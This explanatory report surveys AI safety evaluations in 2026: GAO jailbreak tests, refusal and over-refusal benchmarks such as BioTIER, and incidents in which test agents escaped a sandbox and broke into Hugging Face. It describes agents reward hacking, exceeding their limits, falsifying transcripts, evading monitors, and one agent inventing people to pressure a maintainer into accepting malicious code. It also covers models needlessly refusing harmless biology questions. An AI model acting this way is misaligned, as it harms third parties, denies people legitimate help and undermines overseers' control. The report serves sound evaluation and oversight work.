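In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators behaved like ordinary customers and asked for help planning violent attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, each chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques and, in less than 12 hours per chatbot, obtained information that GAO judged usable for an attack. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours, and GAO thought the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

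In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the investigators used individual accounts and posed as people with little knowledge of AI. They started with prompts prepared from published research. These failed on all four chatbots, so a test limited to them would have given every chatbot a perfect score. The investigators then improvised each follow-up based on the chatbot's last answer. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours without a result, but they got one from each in less than half that time.

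GAO checked the results with outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the locations the chatbots had suggested. It did not build anything and could not confirm every step. It required only that someone could probably carry out the plan, a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed.

The tests can't be used to rank the four companies, because GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving explosives and the other two to one involving the electrical grid, and it did not reveal which result belonged to which company. Four tests are also too few to estimate the general success rate precisely. Even if such investigations succeeded only 47% of the time, the chance of four successes in a row would be about 5%. All four companies have changed their products since the spring.

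OpenAI's response shows that the failure rate depends on whether one counts individual answers or whole tests. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. GAO's investigators nevertheless got what they wanted from ChatGPT in the one test they ran on it. Either three bad answers were enough, or answers that the policy allows can add up to a usable plan. The second possibility is more troubling, because a company could eliminate every policy violation and still have the problem.

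### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Unlike the break rates above, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, accounts for over-refusal. It evaluates 56 models on five sets of requests. Four are based on public tests, and the fifth, written by Artificial Analysis, checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and child abuse. It leaves out subjects such as political bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

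The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It gives refusals extra weight, which can decide how the models rank. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers in an arithmetic mean, A scores 89 and B scores 92. If they count four times as much, A scores 93 and B scores 91. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff might reasonably prefer B, and a regulator worried about weapons might prefer A, so the two separate shares would be more useful to both than the combined score.

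SecureBio reports separately how often models refuse dangerous biology prompts and how often they answer harmless ones. Experts wrote the 542 prompts in its BioTIER test and sorted them into three levels of risk, from topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers over a month in the autumn of 2026. Most scores barely changed, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A score combining the two measures would also have risen, which a reader could have mistaken for better protection against weapons.

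### How far the rankings agree

The rankings agree more on which developers' models are harder to break than on how large the differences are. FAR.AI found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models much harder to break than Google's and xAI's. In Cisco's conversation tests, Grok with reasoning off and Gemini 3 Pro had the two highest break rates, and every Claude model stayed below 17%. Gray Swan's newer results still put OpenAI ahead of Google. These groups used different attacks on different generations of models, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one flawed test. But it does not hold for every model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did best in Cisco's conversation tests, and Grok 4.7 placed third in one of F5's rankings.

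The size of the gap varies far more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported a more than hundredfold difference in cost, while Gray Swan's break rates for Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of two to four. Google may have improved its safeguards between the two models, but FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak would produce a discrepancy anyway. Suppose 100 attacks each work on 80% of requests against one model and 70% against another. The average break rates are similar, but the first model has 100 universal jailbreaks and the second has none. The hundredfold figure is relevant to someone who wants a reusable method, and the smaller figure to someone with a single question.

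Sources agree less about open-weight models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that they fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker. But *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that open-weight and closed models were generally about equally safe, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. A single figure for all open-weight models is of limited use because they vary so much. In Arena's results, MiniMax's open-weight model complied twelve times as often as Inkling 2 Small, which is also open-weight.

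Some of the disagreement may come from whether graders read a model's reasoning or only its answer. The cloud company Ubicloud compared leading open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the open-weight models did well on standardized tests. But on two of its benchmarks, they wrote the forbidden content in their reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. A grader who sees only the answer would pass them, but anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can also read the reasoning.

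## Why safeguards differ between developers, subjects and months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found little sign that more capable models are harder to break, even though a smarter model should be better at recognizing what an attacker wants. Using data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, AISI compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and the models in the contest are now old. But AISI's two years of experience breaking models also suggest that capability has little effect on resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort and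 money that developers put into them.

Differences in safeguards are better explained by which layers a developer builds, which subjects they cover, how the developer adjusts them after release, and which harms it tests for. Effort is a vague explanation, and outsiders cannot see what each company spends.

### One model with and without its layers

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show the effect of layered safeguards more clearly than a comparison between companies could, because all the versions shared one underlying model. When asked for help getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, the production version refused every request, while an early version with only the filters off refused 2.1%. With no biology safeguards, the model did well on the task, scoring 69.8%.

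GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, had scored 72.8% on the same task without safeguards, but it refused every request when only its filters were off. OpenAI's newer model had nearly the same ability, yet its trained refusals almost vanished. Neither capability nor the company's general attitude to safety can explain this difference. Something in the newer model's training probably weakened its refusals.

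The 2.1% figure may slightly exaggerate the problem. According to SecureBio, the early version in some cases replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to evade the screening. That is less dangerous than full cooperation, but someone could apply the same methods to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio's summary does not explain what OpenAI changed in the updated version, which refused every request. The biology filters were off in both tests, so the change must have been elsewhere. The most likely cause is further refusal training, though new standing instructions to the model could have had a similar effect. Because this result covers only one task, it doesn't prove that refusals recovered across the rest of biology.

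OpenAI does look for some setbacks of this kind. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it checked whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still worked on the model. Such checks catch only failures that someone has seen before, and nothing in earlier models had pointed to the missing refusals in GPT-6.2.

OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it has also strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, and that for GPT-5.6 it added filters that read the model's activations. When developers add safeguards this often, a comparison between one company's newest model and another's older one partly reflects the difference in age.

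### Why biology is better defended than other subjects

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its report and Davies's talk give three comparisons:

| What differs | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two models six months apart, both attacked on biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer: two recent models, both attacked on biology | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
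| Subject: one model, attacked on biology and on other harms | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biology) |

In the first comparison, the experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer model. Davies calls time a rough metric, and it depends on the attackers' luck and experience. Each row also covers only one or two models. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference within a single model, and differences in capability can't explain it.

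The figures cover models released up to October 2025, and AISI had not posted a newer edition of its report by late October 2026. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers have also improved their defenses since then, so finding a jailbreak could now take more or less time. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including those that took hours to break.

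AISI gives two reasons for the gap between subjects. First, developers build some filters to block only one kind of misuse. Second, a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend without obstructing legitimate work. Few customers need to know how to make a virus more contagious, so a company can block such questions without losing much business. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and an overly strict filter would annoy many of the programmers who pay for these models. This may be why Google's and xAI's APIs rejected most plainly worded biology requests but none of the cyber ones in FAR.AI's tests.

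### How safeguards change after release

A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. The best evidence comes from BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology prompts. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, set out its three tiers:

- 249 prompts cover the most dangerous topics, such as evading DNA screening or obtaining live high-risk pathogens. SecureBio thinks models should refuse these for all general users.
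- 149 cover research with both good and bad uses, such as general methods of engineering viruses. SecureBio would let verified scientists ask about these.
- 144 are harmless, and models should answer them for everyone. Some are close to the boundary, such as a question about telling antibodies from a vaccine apart from those left by an infection.

The refuse score is the share of the first 398 prompts that a model refuses, and the permit score is the share of the other 144 that it answers. The researchers put each prompt to each model ten times. Unless the developer's system had blocked the request, three other models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that did counted as an answer even if it included warnings.

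BioTIER uses plain requests without jailbreaks, so it measures what a developer has chosen to have its model refuse, not how hard those refusals are to bypass. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high refuse score could still comply after a jailbreak, in a long conversation or when asked in another language. A low score may partly reflect a different policy. For example, a model that refused everything in the most dangerous tier and answered everything in the middle one would score only 249 ÷ 398, or about 63%.

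Among the 52 models tested, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over 40% of the prompts that the top four models wrongly answered came from a single theme in the most dangerous tier. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in this theme, which the researchers keep anonymous.

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first run. In the autumn, SecureBio began running the benchmark regularly on a wider set of models.

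| Model | Period in 2026 | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | changed by about 2 points at most |
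| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | rose slightly, to 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

These shifts are too large to be chance variation between runs, because each score averages thousands of replies (well over a thousand for the permit score). Claude Opus 4.8's nearly identical scores also suggest the method gives stable results when the safeguards don't change.

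The API response shows whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. A filter block returns a code marking the block, while a model refusal appears in the text of what the API reports as a normal reply. In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model. By July, almost all of them were filter blocks, so Google had evidently added a filter or made one much stricter.

The scores imply that Gemini went from refusing about 181 of the 398 dangerous prompts to refusing about 293. The new filter must have stopped the additional 112 or so and most of the prompts that the model itself used to refuse, so the July scores can't show whether the model would still have refused those prompts without the filter. GPT-6.2 Astra's early version is a reason to think it might not have.

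Google's change probably also affected FAR.AI's comparison of four models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Gemini in biology, but it ran its tests between late June and mid-July, when Google's API was rejecting nearly all plain biology requests. If it had run the same tests in early May, Gemini might well have failed in biology too.

The autumn changes also came from the filters, as shown by the different number of blocks. The change to Grok 4.7 looks like a poor tradeoff, because the model answered about 34 more of the dangerous prompts than in early October and at most about three more of the harmless ones. SecureBio does not report why xAI made the change, and xAI may have had reasons unrelated to biology.

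Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 28 more harmless prompts and still refused nearly all the dangerous ones. If Anthropic had only relaxed its filter, some dangerous prompts would probably have got through too. Either the filter became better at distinguishing the two kinds, or it had been so strict that Anthropic could relax it considerably before any dangerous prompt got through. SecureBio points out that Anthropic said in November it had continued to reduce its filters' false alarms.

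### What developers choose to protect and test

Developers don't give all their models the same safeguards. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps to Anthropic's decision to apply its strictest protections to its most capable models. Capability matters here only because Anthropic uses it to decide which models get those protections. Mistral's three models all scored between 9% and 10%, which suggests that the company gave biology refusals a low priority across its range.

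*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study by FAR.AI, introduced a test for persuasion, a harm that gets less attention than weapons. A model is told to persuade a simulated user of a claim, on topics ranging from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment, and automated graders judge whether it tries. The test measures willingness rather than success because it would be unethical to try to persuade real people of the worst claims. Models that refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

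FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made far fewer attempts to persuade, as did a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested the next models in February. On plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts. Google's improvement did not last. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without any jailbreak, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

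That contrast depends partly on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on these topics about 90% of the time with low reasoning, but only about 25% with high reasoning, below the older model's 35%. A customer might choose low reasoning to save money. The prompt's wording mattered less. When the researchers removed two sentences, one presenting the task as research and one urging the model to try as hard as possible, the rate was still 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning level.

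*AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on nearly all general capability benchmarks in late 2025 but found it behind other leading models on safety. Yet Google's Gemini 3 generation refused far more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than the 2.5 generation, which had scored around 10%. A company can improve in one subject while getting worse in another, so a single safety ranking for each developer hides differences between subjects.

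The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that Google could have prevented most of these attempts with existing methods, but not that Google deliberately gave persuasion a low priority. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate rose and fell between successive Gemini Pro releases without any trend. That would make sense if nobody was checking each release against this particular test and the rate shifted as a side effect of other changes. But Google did measure manipulation in some form, because it noted in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones.

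### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A developer may have weaker safeguards because it is careless, or because it decided that strict ones would block too many harmless requests. The BioTIER results give some support to the second explanation. In the original comparison of 52 models, most answered over 98% of harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the models that refused dangerous prompts most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refuse score, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. In late October, Opus 5.5 refused nearly two thirds of the harmless prompts.

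The models' mistakes clustered in questions near the boundary, on subjects such as virology, epidemiology and biosafety. Marshall and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it means the filters were not blocking biology in general. But people who study infectious disease, teach it or treat patients work near that boundary every day, so the mistakes especially affect those with the best reasons to ask. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate cybersecurity work.

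One way to combine the two kinds of error is Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that refused everything would score 0. *RefusalBench*, another benchmark of biology prompts, reports this measure for its own results. Applied to BioTIER, it gives the following scores:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Youden's J |
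|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | about 2% | about 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | about 99% | 43.3% | about 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | about 99% | 62.7% | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | under 2% | about 5 |

Grok 4.7 ranks first on this measure even after xAI loosened its filter. But the measure counts a dangerous answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which few people would accept in biology. If a dangerous answer counts as more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless refusal, Opus 5.5 in November ranks above Grok.

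A defender of looser safeguards could reply that these percentages ignore how rare dangerous requests are. If people asked a million harmless questions near the boundary and ten dangerous ones (both numbers are invented), then at the November rates Opus 5.5 would refuse about 433,000 of the harmless questions and Grok 4.7 about 20,000. Opus would also refuse about two more of the dangerous ones than Grok, though the people who sent those could try again with different wording. Whether refusing those two justifies roughly 413,000 more needless refusals depends on how much harm answering them would do.

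The evidence on that harm is mixed. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant overall difference to novices' success in virology lab work, though so many people failed in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. AISI found a clear effect on planning. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Models have also improved since those studies. With its biology filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. The case for looser safeguards is therefore weaker for the newest models than for those of 2025, and weaker for the few most dangerous topics than for ordinary virology.

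Developers can also reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose by 28 points while its permit score hardly moved. In RefusalBench, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they refused anywhere from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of harmless ones. The 91% figure should be treated with caution, because Kimi K2.6 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The disagreement might be due to different prompts, different grading rules or an extra filter added by the company hosting the model.

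The trade-off seems to get harder as the refuse score approaches 100%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a refuse score of 64.6% and a permit score of 97.2%, at most three points below the other models in its comparison. The loss became large among models with refuse scores above 90%, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could avoid some of that loss by treating users differently, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the middle tier of prompts. They acknowledge that verified scientists might share their logins, and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

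## What models did when tested with reduced safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that refusals and filters would not hide that ability. OpenAI has since argued that the safeguards on its public products would have caught much of what the models did. If so, safeguards built mainly against misuse also reduce the risk from a model's own unexpected actions.

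### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable "pre-release" model. Both had reduced refusals for cyber requests and ran without the production filters for hacking. A week later, OpenAI added that the stronger model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

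OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, spend six days at the company reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

Starting July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work alone and without internet access. On July 8, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared service they used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also got onto the internet through the service. On July 10, one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them for the others.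 By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part in the attack.

The models took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. They also used other people's accounts on outside services to store files and relay traffic. The news site CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

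Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only on July 20, a day after a security alert about its own network. Agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, had gained administrator access to a research cluster on that network.

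OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

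### Why the agents did it

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July account had said that they went there for the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the public paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks without the break-in.

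This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating instead of doing it. Reward hacking is common, and AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It was so extreme here partly because many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow, and agents with more room were more likely to join the message board.

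If the "tens of thousands" of agents numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% found the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized commands until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

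About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it started, so these shares don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more restrained. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have mostly followed routes that the prototype had opened. One of its agents repeated a known attack to run commands on another Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. It is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have broken in on its own.

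METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of what they did. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. METR warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The break-in is better established because Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials and outside account in its own investigation.

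### Incidents in outside tests

Two outside testers reported incidents with OpenAI models that same summer, and in neither case was the prototype the cause. AISI had given agents a simulated network to break into. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and allowed internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test machines, and it stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs:

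| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

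GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) said in an account published on August 4 that the model had reused an access token, tried to get around account limits and registered accounts with outside companies. It had also tried and failed to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet.

In the table, Mythos 5 went out of bounds about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol (21% of runs against 3%). The real difference may be smaller or larger, because the runs influenced one another and are therefore weaker evidence than independent runs would be. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol reused had also come from another company's agent.

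The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit limits on what the agents could do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. The setup made the attacks possible but not inevitable, since 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. Some of the models that stayed within bounds may just have been less capable.

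The other tester, a security company called Irregular, told OpenAI's models to break into a fictional target and assured them that they had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and operated it using credentials it had found. Anthropic has reported four incidents with its own models that began with the same kind of false assurance. Those models also lacked the safeguards of the public versions.

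In the Irregular case, the model seems to have followed its instructions but applied them to the wrong target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognized that they were leaving their task and continued anyway. A safeguard could work well against one of these failures and have no effect on the other.

### Which safeguards were missing

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that the public versions of OpenAI's models have stronger safeguards, designed to block attacks like the one on Hugging Face. That describes their design accurately, but knowing how well they would have worked requires separating their effect from the other differences between the test and public use.

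Several of the differences were not safeguards at all. The task asked for hacking, about a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the agents had very large budgets, and thousands of them shared one service. Changing any of these might have prevented the attack with the models exactly as they were. For the safeguards themselves, OpenAI has published the following:

| Safeguard | In the July test | What OpenAI reports |
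|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Reduced | No test of what full refusals would have done |
| Filters for hacking | Off | Would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym |
| Standing instructions and agent software from public products | Simpler version | Attacks on infrastructure can fall to under 1% of the earlier rate |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked |
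| Monitor on the model's reasoning | Off | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

The sandbox is missing from this table because it was in place and failed. OpenAI has since tightened it, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A sandbox also offers little protection in the many public uses where an agent needs internet access.

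Refusals and filters could have stopped the attack simply by stopping the test. ExploitGym openly asks a model to exploit software, so a model with full refusals might have declined the task, and a filter might have blocked the request before it reached the model. METR didn't examine the filters but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The filters also hindered its researchers when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, until OpenAI switched them off.

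During training in May, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to break into the shared service to reach the internet. This is a harder case for both safeguards. The request was harmless, like the hospital employee's request for a report, so only a safeguard that looked at the agent's actions could have helped.

**Instructions and agent software.** After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced the simple prompt from the July test with a public product's standing instructions, which tell the model to stay within bounds, and ran the model in that product's agent software. OpenAI doesn't report rerunning any other part of the test.

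That is a very large effect for a change that takes so little effort, and it makes sense that a model trained to follow instructions would behave better when it has some about boundaries. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. Its reports do not give the original rate, the number of runs or the model it tested, and they call the product ChatGPT in some places and Codex in another. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so readers can't tell from the figure which one lowered the rate.

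Cutting the rate a hundredfold also does not always cut the risk a hundredfold. Suppose that one agent in 100 attacks outside systems under the simple prompt, and one in 10,000 under the public one (both numbers are invented). With 10,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 100 to one, but the chance of at least one attacker is still 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. In July, a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers, and hundreds of others followed. If attackers had been as rare as one in 10,000, that agent would probably have had no followers, and the damage might have been far smaller. A customer running five agents would get nearly the full benefit of the lower rate, while a company running tens of thousands at once would get less.

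OpenAI tested its action reviewer, a model that checks what agents do, on records of the agents' actions in July. In Codex, the reviewer checks actions that need special permission and can block them or ask the user. It flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. This is a good result, since an attack with many steps can fail if one of them is blocked. However, the July agents spent days looking for ways around obstacles, and a live agent, unlike a recorded one, might have responded to a blocked action by trying another. OpenAI recommends the reviewer to its customers, so those who leave it off presumably don't get its protection.

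**Monitoring of reasoning.** The claim that a monitor would have alerted staff more than a day early also rests on old records. Hindsight is a bigger problem here because OpenAI reached this conclusion after improving the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. A monitor tuned on an attack ought to detect that attack, but the next one may look different. Still, the July agents would have been easy to catch. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and METR found them uninterested in disguising that reasoning even while they worked on falsifying the record of their actions.

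The models had some success falsifying transcripts. METR found faked entries in about 7% of them, and all of the fakes were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Later models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors when instructed to, though it also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions.

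On June 27, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly identified the test that had caused it and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This change may matter as much as the monitor, because an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

### What a full rerun would have to show

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports rerunning the July test with all the production safeguards on, and the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not include the effectiveness of safeguards. The incidents therefore show what capable models can do without most of their safeguards, but not how much of the risk each safeguard removes.

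The published figures can't be combined to fill the gap. If the public instructions left 1% of attacks and the reviewing model typically missed a fifth of attacks (an invented figure), 0.2% would get through only if the remaining attacks were as easy to flag as the others. They may well be harder, because an agent that attacks despite clear instructions may have concluded that it has permission, as the one that waited for "GO" did, and the reviewing model might accept the same reasoning.

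Repeating ExploitGym with every safeguard switched on would not settle the matter either, because the filters would probably block the task at the start. A more useful experiment would give agents harmless tasks they cannot complete, like the spreadsheet task in May, and add one safeguard at a time. It would also need a model as persistent as the prototype, which OpenAI has since shut down.

The outside incidents show why each safeguard needs its own test. An instruction to stay within the task would probably not have helped in Irregular's test, because the model appears to have mistaken the real website for part of the test. A hacking filter might have blocked that attack, because it exploited a basic security flaw. In AISI's most serious case, much of the harm came from inventing people and pressuring a stranger. A filter for attack code could have caught the malicious code and still let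 the messages through.

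## Whether models with strong refusals also act with restraint

OpenAI's July test ran with most safeguards off, so it can't show whether a model that is hard to misuse also behaves better when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Gray Swan, which publishes the break rates for weapons requests, also measures reward hacking. Among the few models with both results, those that resist misuse better also reward hack less. But Anthropic's models, which resist misuse well, have broken into real systems during tests.

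### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan gives agents ordinary jobs and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

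In one scenario, the agent must free up space in a build cache, where programming teams keep files to avoid generating them again. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This was an unexpected action as well as a cheat, because nobody had asked the agent to damage another team's work.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
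|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
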